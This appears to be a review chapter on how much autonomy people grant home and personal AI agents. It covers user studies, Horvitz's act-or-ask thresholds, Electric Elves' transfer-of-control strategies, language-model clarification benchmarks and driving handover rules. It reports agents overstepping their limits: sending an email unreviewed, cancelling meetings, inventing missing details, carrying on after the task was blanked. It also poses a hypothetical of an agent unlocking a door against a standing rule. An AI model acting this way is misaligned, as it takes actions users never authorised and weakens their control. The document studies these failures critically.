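Everyone began at the suggestions-only level. Five of the 10 people in the shorter study moved to the semi-autonomous level, and two of them later moved back. In the longer study, four of the 12 people moved to the semi-autonomous level. Nobody in either study chose full autonomy.

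Nine of the 22 participants let the agent commit their money without asking, so that last result isn't a refusal to let software act alone. But none of them gave up the text message, which arrived before the new tariff took effect, so they could still change the tariff. One participant, Greta, said she would like to know if something changed.

The Essex survey is also hard to compare with these studies because they label levels of autonomy differently. In the survey, 27.6% of respondents would have left energy wholly to the agent, compared with none of Alan's participants. But Alan's semi-autonomous level let the agent act without permission, which the Essex survey allowed only at full autonomy. Alan's participants were therefore at least as willing as the survey's respondents to let the agent act without asking.

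People using the same software for the same task differed in how much they let it decide. Those who let it switch for them said they were busy, travelling or feeling lazy, and one was a parish priest with little time to spare. Some who only took suggestions from it liked to control what they spent. Another, Evelyn, said she would never let it choose automatically because she might not agree with its choice.

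Keeping control of the decision did not clearly improve people's choices. The agent assumed that each day's electricity use would match the previous day's, and in the longer study it found the cheapest tariff 65% of the time. Participants ended up with the cheapest tariff 61% of the time, counting both the tariffs chosen by hand and those chosen automatically.

People could help the agent in one respect, because they knew their own plans. All but one participant in the longer study told it at least once how much electricity they expected to use, for instance because they planned to do laundry or have guests. Of these 110 corrections, 85 (77%) led to the right tariff. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 65%, since people chose which days to correct. Still, it suggests a sensible division of work, in which the household supplies its plans and the agent does the arithmetic. The agent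 also influenced one participant's plans, as she put off her laundry to suit a tariff it had already chosen.

When the agent chose badly, participants mostly blamed themselves for not having told it something. *Tariff agent* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2016) concludes that people take responsibility for an agent's mistakes when they can adjust its autonomy, and that this helps keep them engaged despite the mistakes. Neither study had a comparison group with a fixed level of autonomy, so the adjustable levels may not be the cause of either effect. Participants may have felt responsible because they knew about the laundry and the agent didn't.

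The studies also include a small test of whether people do what they say. Some participants in the shorter study said they would want less frequent reports if they used the system for longer. Alan added options for reports every three days, every five days or every week, but all 12 households in the longer study kept the daily reports.

Perhaps the reports were more useful than people had expected. But people had also started with daily reports, just as eight of the 12 had started with suggestions only and stayed there. If Alan had started everyone at full autonomy, more of them might have stayed at that level. The studies show which settings people were content to keep at least as much as which ones they preferred.

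### A home that contradicts its occupant

Tariff Agent made mistakes, but it did not undo what its users had just done. Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, tested how people react to a home that does. Volunteers moved around a simulated living room, mostly in a web browser, and used a virtual phone to carry out small tasks such as turning on the lamp or opening the blinds. The experimenters gave the home one of four levels of automation:

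- At level 0, it carried out commands and did nothing else.
- At level 1, it offered information or suggestions, such as a warning about high energy use.
- At level 2, it proposed an action and waited for a yes or no.
- At level 3, it acted without telling the volunteer, who could not stop it.

They also varied how often the home sent messages or acted, and how strongly it contradicted the volunteer. In a typical strong conflict, the volunteer turned on the lights and the home turned them off to save energy. Combining the four levels with two frequencies and two conflict intensities gave 16 versions of the home. Each volunteer experienced one version, then filled in questionnaires on trust and acceptance.

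| Level | Trust | Acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: obeys commands | 6.71 | 3.93 |
| 1: informs or suggests | 5.12 | 3.75 |
| 2: asks first | 6.35 | 4.43 |
| 3: acts without telling | 5.83 | 3.89 |

Acceptance covered whether people would find the home useful and buy it. It was highest when the home asked before acting, which fits the finding that Essex respondents liked rules they could confirm.

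Conflict lowered both trust and acceptance. When there was a lot of conflict, people trusted the home that acted without telling them significantly less than the one that only obeyed, but the difference was not significant when there was little conflict. A resident might therefore be content with silent automation of the lights until it turns off a lamp they have just switched on.

The low trust at level 1 counts against the view that less autonomy is always more welcome. Message frequency had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.19), although the paper's abstract says it did. This makes nagging a less likely explanation for the low trust, even though one version showed a warning about energy use every 30 seconds.

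The evidence for all of these differences is fairly weak. The site collected 324 responses, but judging from the statistics, only about 128 remained after the experimenters removed careless or suspect ones, or about eight people for each version of the home. Most were young men, and all had known the house for only a few minutes when they judged it. The experiment also measured how people react to a level that somebody else has set, which may not match what they would choose themselves.

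### Agents that write to other people

People may want an agent with access to their email to ask for permission differently from a thermostat, because a thermostat can annoy the people in the house but the agent can embarrass its user in front of a professor or an employer. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* reports an experiment in which 450 people had an agent speak for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Beforehand, they supplied real personal information and marked what they did not want the others to know.

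People whose agent asked only when it detected something sensitive reported more trust, less privacy concern and a stronger sense of control than people whose agent asked before every message. People whose agent never asked did not differ significantly from those whose agent always asked in trust, privacy concern or willingness to use the agent. People with the selective agent were also somewhat better at noticing that it had disclosed something private (68%, compared with 62% for the agent that always asked and 58% for the one that never asked).

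The experimenters suggest that constant requests tire people, and that approving each message then gives them little sense of control. The most popular level in the Essex survey avoids constant requests because it needs one approval per rule rather than one per action. But the experimenters' result comes from a single session of about 15 minutes, and the other members of the chat were software, so no participant's secrets reached a real colleague.

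*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a Virginia Tech study, compared several kinds of task using a single agent. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each student did five tasks and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each one.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
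| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that coursework is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent least with the email, and this was by far the task on which they most wanted it to ask first. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to the student, and all 20 students objected, though most rated the email adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation.

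"Without authorisation" needs qualifying, because one student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written. The student had not read the email, and still thought the agent should have waited for someone to review it. A person who asks an agent to write and send something may well expect to see the text before it goes out, and an agent that takes the request literally will disappoint them.

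Like the people who kept their texts from Tariff Agent, students wanted to know what the software had done. Eight of the 20 were surprised to find that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it, though the file was harmless and the schedule was useful.

Pochampally and colleagues argue that high stakes alone do not make people want to approve an agent's actions. Checking coursework had the highest stakes of the five tasks, yet it was the one people least wanted to approve. They suggest that people want to approve actions that are irreversible and visible to others. But in the coursework task the agent only identified the right file and checked for missing material, leaving the student to submit it. The comparison is therefore partly between advice and action, and the researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate these explanations.

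The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect a weaker result. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and the agent's only earlier task was to look something up, which may have made the sent email more of a shock. But the students knew the message went to a test account, and they would probably have been more cautious if it had gone to a real professor.

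### Harmless actions and work done overnight

Even a trivial, reversible action can damage trust if the user has asked for a say in it. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) had 30 students and professionals judge scenarios about agents that offer help unprompted. In one scenario, someone taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding anything to the calendar. The agent asks before booking one review session, but on a later day it books a similar session without asking. The second booking is correct, clashes with nothing, and takes seconds to delete.

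Across the scenarios, trust on a five-point scale fell by an average of 1.86 when an agent that had respected such a preference then ignored it, and rose by only 1.27 when the agent respected it again. In one sequence, trust started at 4.43 and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the agent's final action as entirely suitable. In the calendar scenario, the breach is hard to miss because the user has repeated the instruction the day before. Because the scenarios test reactions to broken instructions, they are weaker evidence about people who never gave any.

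Timing made an even larger difference to what participants would accept. Only 26.7% welcomed correct help that competed with what the user was already doing, while 97.8% accepted work the agent did overnight, even though it needed correcting in the morning. Participants were reading about someone else's week, and a person who wakes up to a flawed draft on a busy day may be less willing to accept it. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that people readily hand over preparation, such as a draft or a set of results to review, if it does not interrupt them.

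### What predicts willingness to delegate

The clearest pattern in the studies is that people are reluctant to hand over tasks where a mistake could expose something to other people, such as controlling curtains or handling email. A resident can close a curtain again in seconds, but by then a neighbour may have seen in. To judge whether an action is reversible, designers should therefore ask whether the person can still prevent the consequence, rather than whether the device can return to its earlier state. In ordinary use, people can still prevent the consequences of a mistake with lights, heating or a comparison of job offers, and they handed these tasks over fairly easily.

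People's willingness to delegate a task also depends on whether the agent can know what they want. This explains why they kept control of entertainment and bedtime but delegated lighting and the alarm. The evidence is mostly old and comes from studies of agents that had to infer everything from sensors and habits. People can now tell a home assistant that they want something quiet tonight, which may have made entertainment easier to delegate, but none of these studies tested that.

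These studies are weak evidence of how stakes affect what people hand over, because nobody in them stood to lose much. Students did not mind an agent checking important coursework, and Essex respondents were fairly relaxed about automatic locking. The largest reward was in Alan's heating trial, where each household kept whatever remained of a £100 budget. We cannot infer from these results how people would treat an agent that could empty a bank account or leave a frail parent in a cold house.

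Task features predict what people want on average but are much less useful for predicting what one household will want. Tariff Agent gave everyone the same task and the same information, and about two in five let the agent act without asking. A company selling such an agent has to pick a starting level of autonomy for all its customers. That choice may matter more than any feature of the task, since many of Alan's participants never changed their starting level.

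## Deciding when the agent should act, ask or hand over

An agent with a set level of autonomy still has decisions to make. A resident may let the agent open the bedroom curtains in the morning without asking, but the agent has to judge each time whether the resident is still getting dressed. If the agent can also ask, it has to judge whether the question is worth the interruption.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, gave a rule for such cases. Horvitz was responding to the dispute between Shneiderman and Maes, and wanted to combine interfaces that people control directly with agents that account for their uncertainty about what the user wants.

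### Acting or doing nothing

The agent starts with an estimate, p, of how likely the user is to want the action. There are four possible outcomes, since the user may or may not want the action and the agent may or may not take it. Horvitz gives each outcome a value, but only two differences between these values affect the choice. One is the benefit, b, of taking a wanted action rather than leaving it undone. The other is the harm, h, of taking an unwanted action rather than doing nothing.

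An agent that acts gains b with probability p and loses h with probability 1 − p. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of acting is pb − (1 − p)h. Acting is better than doing nothing when this value is above zero, which means p is greater than h/(b + h).

Suppose b is 1 for both lights and curtains. Turning on an unwanted light does about as much harm as turning on a wanted one does good, so h is 1 and the agent should act if p is above 0.5. Opening the curtains on someone half dressed does much more harm. If h is 9, the agent should act only if p is above 0.9.

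The threshold also changes with circumstances. In Horvitz's examples, an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. So an agent with the same estimate of p could be right to turn on a light at six o'clock and wrong to do so at eight, when the resident is watching a film.

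### When a question is worth its cost

Let c be the harm done by asking a question, mainly by interrupting the user. If the user answers at once and correctly, the agent will act only when the user wants the action, so the expected value of asking is pb − c.

Asking is better than doing nothing when pb is greater than c, which means p is above c/b. It is better than acting without asking when (1 − p)h, the expected harm that the question prevents, is greater than c, which means p is below 1 − c/h. The agent should therefore ask when p lies between c/b and 1 − c/h.

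If b is 1 and c is 0.2, the agent should ask about the lights when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and about the curtains when p is between 0.2 and about 0.98. The table gives the expected values at four points.

| Chance the action is wanted | Ask about either | Act on the lights | Act on the curtains | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −4.00 | Ask about both |
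| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.00 | Light: act. Curtains: ask |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Act on both |

The lower limit is the same for lights and curtains because it doesn't depend on h. When the agent thinks an action is probably unwanted, it chooses between asking and doing nothing, and neither can open curtains that someone wants closed. But doing nothing can be harmful in other cases. If a frail person's bedroom may be getting too cold, the benefit of turning on the heating might be 20, and the lower limit falls to 0.01. The agent should then ask even when it is almost sure that the person is warm enough.

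The range of p in which the agent should ask shrinks as questions become more disruptive, and it can disappear. Suppose the resident is on a work call and c rises to 0.6. For the lights, no value of p justifies asking, so the agent should act if p is above 0.5 and otherwise leave them alone. For the curtains, it should still ask when p is between 0.6 and about 0.93. An agent that used the same fixed confidence threshold for every question would get at least one of these cases wrong.

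Horvitz tested the approach in LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated how likely the user was to want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit. When it could not work out the day, it displayed the relevant week instead of guessing. This reduced h, because showing roughly the right week still saves the user some work, whereas a wrong appointment creates more.

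LookOut came with default values for the outcomes, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Setting the thresholds may be more practical in a home, since many people who couldn't put a number on the harm of an open curtain could still tell an agent to ask more often about the bedroom.

### When nobody answers

The calculation above assumes that the user replies immediately, but LookOut also allowed for silence. In one mode, an animated character asked the question and waited for a time that depended on the estimate of p. If the user did not reply, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This was reasonable for appointments, since the user could still make one later, but it would not work if other people were waiting for the decision.

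In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) dealt with that harder case in Electric Elves, a system for their research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an agent called Friday that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations, order lunch and track the user's location. Its most frequent and difficult decision was whether its user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user could usually judge this better than Friday, but might not answer if they were driving or away from their desk.

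The first version of Friday learned from examples. It recorded about a dozen facts about each situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned one set of rules for choosing an action and another for deciding whether to ask. When the second set led Friday to ask, it waited indefinitely for a reply, which left colleagues sitting in the meeting room when the user didn't answer.

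The researchers then added a time limit. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday decided by itself. This improved matters, but once the system was running all day there were four serious failures:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
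- A Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, after another time limit expired.

The meeting that Friday postponed almost 50 times shows how a sensible rule can have bad results. Each five-minute delay was correct according to what Friday had learned, and a single one would have bothered nobody much. But Friday didn't account for the nuisance to the other people or for how many delays it had already made. It also didn't plan ahead, so it never evaluated whether one delay of an hour might have been better than a dozen short ones.

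### Planning a sequence of transfers

Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single choice between acting and asking was too rigid. They proposed transfer-of-control strategies, in which the agent plans a sequence of transfers in advance and stops as soon as someone makes the decision. They write H for giving control to the human and A for giving it to the agent, with any time limit in brackets. H(5)A gives the human up to five minutes to decide before the agent does. D changes the arrangements with other people, for instance by postponing the meeting. In H(5)DH(10)A, the agent asks the human, postpones the meeting after five minutes without a decision, allows ten more minutes and then decides.

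To compare strategies, the agent needs four ingredients:

- how good a decision each party is likely to make
- how likely each party is to reply by a given time
- how much it costs to leave the decision unmade
- what it costs to change the arrangements, and how much time the change buys

The expected value of a strategy is the average quality of the decision, minus the average penalty for waiting and for any changes in the arrangements. An example with made-up numbers shows how this produces a time limit. A meeting is about to start, and the user or the agent has to decide whether the others should begin without the user. The user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 3. The user replies at a constant rate of 0.2 a minute, so a reply takes five minutes on average. The penalty for keeping the others waiting for t minutes is 0.1t², which is 0.1 after one minute and 10 after ten.

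The agent can compare what it gains and loses by waiting a little longer. A reply would improve the decision by 7, and replies come at a rate of 0.2 a minute, so waiting gains 0.2 × 7, or 1.4 a minute. The loss from waiting grows by 0.2t a minute. The gain is larger until t reaches 7, so the best strategy of this form is H(7)A.

The user has about a 75% chance of replying within seven minutes, so the decision is worth about 8.3 on average. Waiting subtracts about 2.0 on average, which leaves an expected value of about 6.2. If the agent decides at once, the value is 3. If it waits indefinitely, it always gets the user's better decision, but waiting subtracts 5 on average, which leaves a value of 5.

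The exact limit matters little in this case, since a limit of five or ten minutes would still give about 6.1. But a five-minute limit works badly when circumstances change, as the next table shows. In the second row, the agent is likely to make a damaging decision, such as wrongly cancelling the meeting. In the third, the user is out and takes an hour to reply on average.

| Situation | Best time limit | Value with the best limit | Value with five minutes |
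| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 7 minutes | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Agent's decision is worth −10 | 20 minutes | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Replies take an hour on average | 35 seconds | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The researchers had much the same problem with their five-minute limit. It was too short when Friday was likely to make a costly mistake, and it wasted everyone's time when the user was unlikely to reply. Scerri and colleagues found that users took about five minutes to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation, so no single limit could suit all three.

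A limit is useful here only because the loss from waiting grows at an increasing rate. If it grew by a steady 1 a minute, waiting would always gain more than it lost, and the agent should leave the decision with the user indefinitely. If it grew by a steady 2 a minute, the agent should decide at once. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For a home agent, this means many questions need no deadline. The agent can leave a question about reordering coffee on a screen for a day, as long as the resident has some coffee left.

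Postponing can also be worthwhile. Suppose that after seven minutes of silence the agent can postpone the meeting at a cost of 1, which resets the waiting cost to its starting value, and then wait another seven minutes. The expected value rises from about 6.2 to about 6.8. Later postponements usually cost more because they annoy people more. Scerri and colleagues therefore made the cost depend on how often Friday had already moved the meeting, and they ruled out a fourth postponement.

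### How the revised agents performed

In the revised Electric Elves, Friday chose its strategy with a Markov decision process, which plans under uncertainty by finding the best action for every situation the agent might reach. The plan for a single meeting covered 2,800 situations, which differed by factors such as the time left, the user's location and the number of earlier delays.

Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agent usually made at least half of the delays on its own. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early.

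In their calculations, the best strategy depended on the user's location. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking first and then deciding was worth 41.9, compared with 14.8 for deciding at once and −277 for waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding at once.

In simulations, Friday planned to ask the user more often as the penalty for changing a meeting rose, and then less often as it rose further. The user's opinion is most valuable when the penalty is moderate, because a mistake hardly matters when the penalty is small, so the agent can decide. When the penalty is very large, the agent can be confident that it should leave the meeting alone.

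The trial is encouraging for planned strategies, but it was not a controlled comparison. The users belonged to the group that built the system, and the designers had penalised the mistakes they already knew about. Some users adapted to Friday by coming to meetings a minute or two early so that their agent would not decide they were late and postpone the meeting, an inconvenience that a count of bad decisions leaves out. Users also felt they had less privacy when Friday posted their location on a web page. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) later listed privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons in *Electric Elves*.

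The complicated planner was not always necessary. For choosing who would give the group's weekly presentation, circumstances varied so little that three lines of code following one fixed strategy closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the full planner. A household agent that asks one kind of question, always of someone at home, may need only a sensible time limit.

### Can a language model estimate the numbers?

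LookOut needed training examples to estimate p for one kind of request, but a language model can put a probability on almost any guess about what someone wants. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability. The model lists the user's possible intentions with a probability for each, then works out how each possible answer to a question would change those probabilities. The question's value is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the burden of asking it, and otherwise acts.

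Horvitz's case is a simple version of this, with one possible action that the user either wants or does not. The value of a question is then the smaller of pb and (1 − p)h. Asking when this value exceeds c gives the same limits as before. The general method can also choose among several questions, such as whether a traveller cares more about the price or the departure time.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives for each condition. It also asked more questions when more was at stake. In medical diagnosis, it kept asking after a method based on confidence alone would have stopped.

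The model did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In one set of tests that combined animal guessing with diagnosis, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero. An agent with accurate estimates should do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks, so the model was evidently overestimating the value of some of its questions. Dong and colleagues found that its probabilities were less accurate for diagnosis than for animals.

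Accurate probabilities are hardest to get when the agent is nearly certain, which is also where they matter most. For the curtains, the agent should act without asking only when p is above about 0.98, a threshold that allows about one mistake in 45 decisions. With one decision each morning, a single mistake would take well over a month to appear on average, and a household would need much longer to tell whether the agent's 0.98 was really 0.9. The developer could pool data from many homes, but people in different homes get dressed at different times.

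Estimating h is a separate problem. Dong and colleagues avoided it by fixing the stakes in advance, so that correctly naming an animal was worth 1 and a correct diagnosis was worth 10. A language model would probably rate emailing an employer as riskier than searching the user's files. But it may have no information that a guest is asleep on the sofa, which would make turning on the living-room light much more of a nuisance.

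Overestimating the harm is safer than underestimating it. If the agent treats the lights like curtains, the worst result is an unnecessary question, which lowers the value by 0.2. If it treats the curtains like lights, it will open them without asking when p is 0.85, which has an expected value of −0.5, compared with 0.65 for asking. Overestimating everything would bring back the constant questions that people dislike, so the advice suits a few risky actions better than the whole house.

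An agent can sometimes learn what a user wants by acting and being corrected, instead of asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes into account the information gained from such corrections. For example, an agent unsure which lamp the resident means can turn one on and see whether they object. This works for lamps but not for bedroom curtains, because the correction must be quick and the mistake must have no lasting effect.

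### How often language-model agents ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that language models could recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely sought clarification when they had to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents improved their answers but made them less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This tendency could matter a good deal for a personal assistant with access to email and a calendar, which always has plenty of such material.

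When agents do not ask, they often invent what is missing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that agents in an earlier benchmark, Noisy-ToolBench, tended to make up missing details for their tools rather than ask. In another, ClarifyMT-Bench, ten models asked too little, especially as conversations went on. *ClarEval* (2026) found similar behaviour in coding agents. An agent told to "clean up" some data might assume that this means deleting every row with a gap in it. Other agents did ask, but only something like "Can you provide more details?", which leaves the user to work out what the agent needs.

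*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested an extreme case by replacing the task description with "xxxx" partway through and letting the agents either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol carried on with an ordinary action in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 94.6% in an online shop and 36.7% in a science environment. Not every action was unreasonable, because the agents could still see their earlier actions, which sometimes suggested what to do next. But in some responses, the agent acknowledged that the task was missing and went ahead anyway.

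Telling a model to ask when it needs to doesn't reliably get it to ask useful questions at the right time. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore used separate rewards to train when the model asks and what it asks. The first depended on whether it asked when a request was ambiguous, and the second on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the correct answer.

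The second reward resembles the value of information, but information can improve an agent's answer without improving its decision. A resident's favourite colour might help an agent describe the perfect lamp without affecting which of two lamps in stock it should buy. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a benchmark that separates the two effects. It gives agents planning problems with some facts hidden, and a program calculates exactly how much each hidden fact could change the best plan. Some of the hidden facts make no difference, so an agent cannot do well just by asking about everything.

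The timing of a question matters too, because an agent that asks late in a long task may have to undo work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 tasks with incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points. In one set of tasks that used online tools, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. The rate was 78% if they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Information about which data to use was less urgent, and supplying it halfway through still helped slightly.

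The paper's summary goes further and says that information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none. This contradicts the paper's own results for repairing software, where learning the goal nine tenths of the way through still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. The advice to settle the goal early is sound, but an agent that discovers a serious doubt late in the job should still ask.

In a separate test, three models from late 2025 could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. None asked early enough to get the full benefit of asking about a missing goal. Claude completed more tasks than GPT-5.2 despite asking less often, but the models differ in too many ways to conclude that its questions were better.

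### Wanting an action and permitting it

A high p means that the user probably wants the action, but not that they have permitted it. Suppose a resident asks the agent to get the house ready for their sister's visit. The agent can be almost certain that the resident wants the front door unlocked for her. If it followed the expected-value rule alone, it would unlock the door. But the resident has a standing rule that the agent must never do so, and a request to prepare the house does not cancel that rule.

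This mistake is easy to make because people usually describe the result they want in more detail than the powers they are granting. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a user may authorise an agent to gather information while expecting to keep control of the important decisions. Someone who asks for help with a holiday may want a list of hotels and not a non-refundable booking, however well the agent has guessed their taste. People can therefore feel delegation regret even when the work is good.

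Keeping the rule and assigning unauthorised actions a very high h would not reliably prevent them. Even with h at 999 and c at 0.2, the agent would act without asking once p passed 0.9998, and an overconfident model could easily produce a probability that high. This approach also misdescribes the objection, because h is the harm of an action the user does not want, whereas the resident may want the door open and still refuse to let software open it.

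Scerri and colleagues let users of Electric Elves forbid particular actions or situations, and some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Friday's planner compared plans by expected value only if they respected these prohibitions, so no benefit could outweigh a prohibition. It also avoided steps that might later leave it with only forbidden options.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) applies the same separation to questions. Its agent keeps a record of permissions apart from its beliefs about the user, and an answer changes the record only if it contains a verified grant of permission. If the agent asks whether the sister is still coming at four and the resident replies "yes", the agent becomes more confident that she is coming but gains no permission to unlock the door. If the resident has allowed exceptions to the rule, the agent could ask to unlock the door once, at four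 on Friday, and a "yes" would cover that one occasion.

Silence should not count as permission either. H(7)A is a good strategy for a meeting that the agent may reschedule. For an action that needs approval, the strategy cannot end in A, so after seven minutes the agent must leave things as they are, ask someone else with the authority, or choose a permitted alternative. It could message the sister that nobody has answered yet.

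If a resident has approved opening the curtains on 60 mornings in a row, p may rise above 0.98, and the agent would stop asking under the expected-value rule. That is reasonable if the resident wanted questions only when the agent was unsure, but wrong if they wanted a say every time, like the language student in the study by Oh and colleagues. The agent cannot tell from 60 identical answers which the resident wants. It could find out by asking whether it may open the curtains without checking first from now on.

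## Handing control over and taking it back

An agent that has decided to hand over a task still has to make sure someone else takes it over safely. Suppose an agent runs the heating for a frail woman who lives alone, and the boiler cuts out on a January evening. The agent can't repair it, but her son, who lives twenty minutes away, probably can.

The agent first has to get the person's attention. He could miss a silent notification among a dozen others, so a phone call would be better. The agent also has to find out whether he is able to take over. He may not have read a message that was delivered, and even a tap on "OK" is weak evidence that he can take over, since he may be on a train to another city. The agent would learn more by asking whether he can reach the house by ten.

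He then needs to know the state of the task. The bedroom is at 18.5 degrees and losing half a degree an hour, the agent has tried to restart the boiler twice, and an electric heater is running by the bed. If the agent doesn't tell him about the restarts, he will waste time trying a third. If it doesn't mention the heater, he may bring another and overload the circuit.

It must also be clear who is in control. The agent should keep managing the heating until he accepts. Once he has accepted, it must stop trying to restart the boiler, because he may have the cover off. If nobody accepts, the agent needs a safe fallback. It should keep the electric heater on and try a neighbour, because switching everything off, though right for an unattended oven, would leave the woman without heat.

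### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

Handover rules are much more detailed for driving than for the home. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself at up to 130 km/h. The system works only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Drivers can use the car's screens for other things but must remain able to take over.

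When the system reaches something it cannot handle, such as roadworks or the driver's exit, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take back the driving. The regulation sets out what happens next:

- At the start, the car gives a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and its screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving. The system keeps driving.
- Within four seconds, the warning escalates, and it must now include a vibration if the car is moving.
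- If the driver has not responded, the system begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop in the safest place it can reach, while aiming not to brake harder than 4 m/s².
- After the stop, the system switches off. The car will not move without manual input, and the driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start.

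The system normally has to wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start at once after a severe failure. The driver can still take over while the manoeuvre is under way.

The car also monitors the driver's readiness before any demand. If the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the system issues a transition demand. It gives a warning if it has detected fewer than two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. Issuing a demand to a driver who seems to be asleep makes sense because the car will stop if the driver doesn't wake up.

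A driver's readiness to take over is hard to measure. A camera can confirm that the driver is looking ahead, but not that the driver is paying attention. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, from the European road-safety council ETSC, raises this objection to separate rules for cars whose drivers must watch the road throughout. Regulation 157 has the same weakness, because it accepts the direction of the driver's gaze or head as a sign of attention. It also requires drivers to hold the wheel as they take over, which helps a little by showing that they can at least act.

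The system must keep driving during the demand because at 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 160 or so. The demand for a motorway exit must therefore start at least 520 metres before it, unless the car slows down in the meantime. But the regulation requires the sensors to detect things only 150 metres ahead at that speed, which the car covers in about four seconds. If a stationary lorry comes into view at that distance, the car has to brake by itself. The handover is useful for problems that the car can survive for ten seconds, but it cannot be the main protection against sudden ones.

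A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One part, draft Regulation 185, is still pending. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the parties on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

In October 2026 four countries and the same safety council proposed changes to the handover in these new rules (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The system would reduce its control gradually as the driver took over, and could take back full control if the driver was not controlling the car safely. If the driver was not properly engaged when the time ran out, the system would end the handover and bring the car to a safe state, or could resume driving if the driver had started the handover. A gradual transfer avoids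 a sudden gap in control, but the driver and the system share control for the last few seconds. During that time, a driver who feels the wheel resist may not know whether the road or the software is causing it.

### How long drivers take

Ten seconds is generous compared with the 2.72 seconds that drivers take on average to take over from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) calculated that average from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the warning, or from the critical event if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button to take over. Averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

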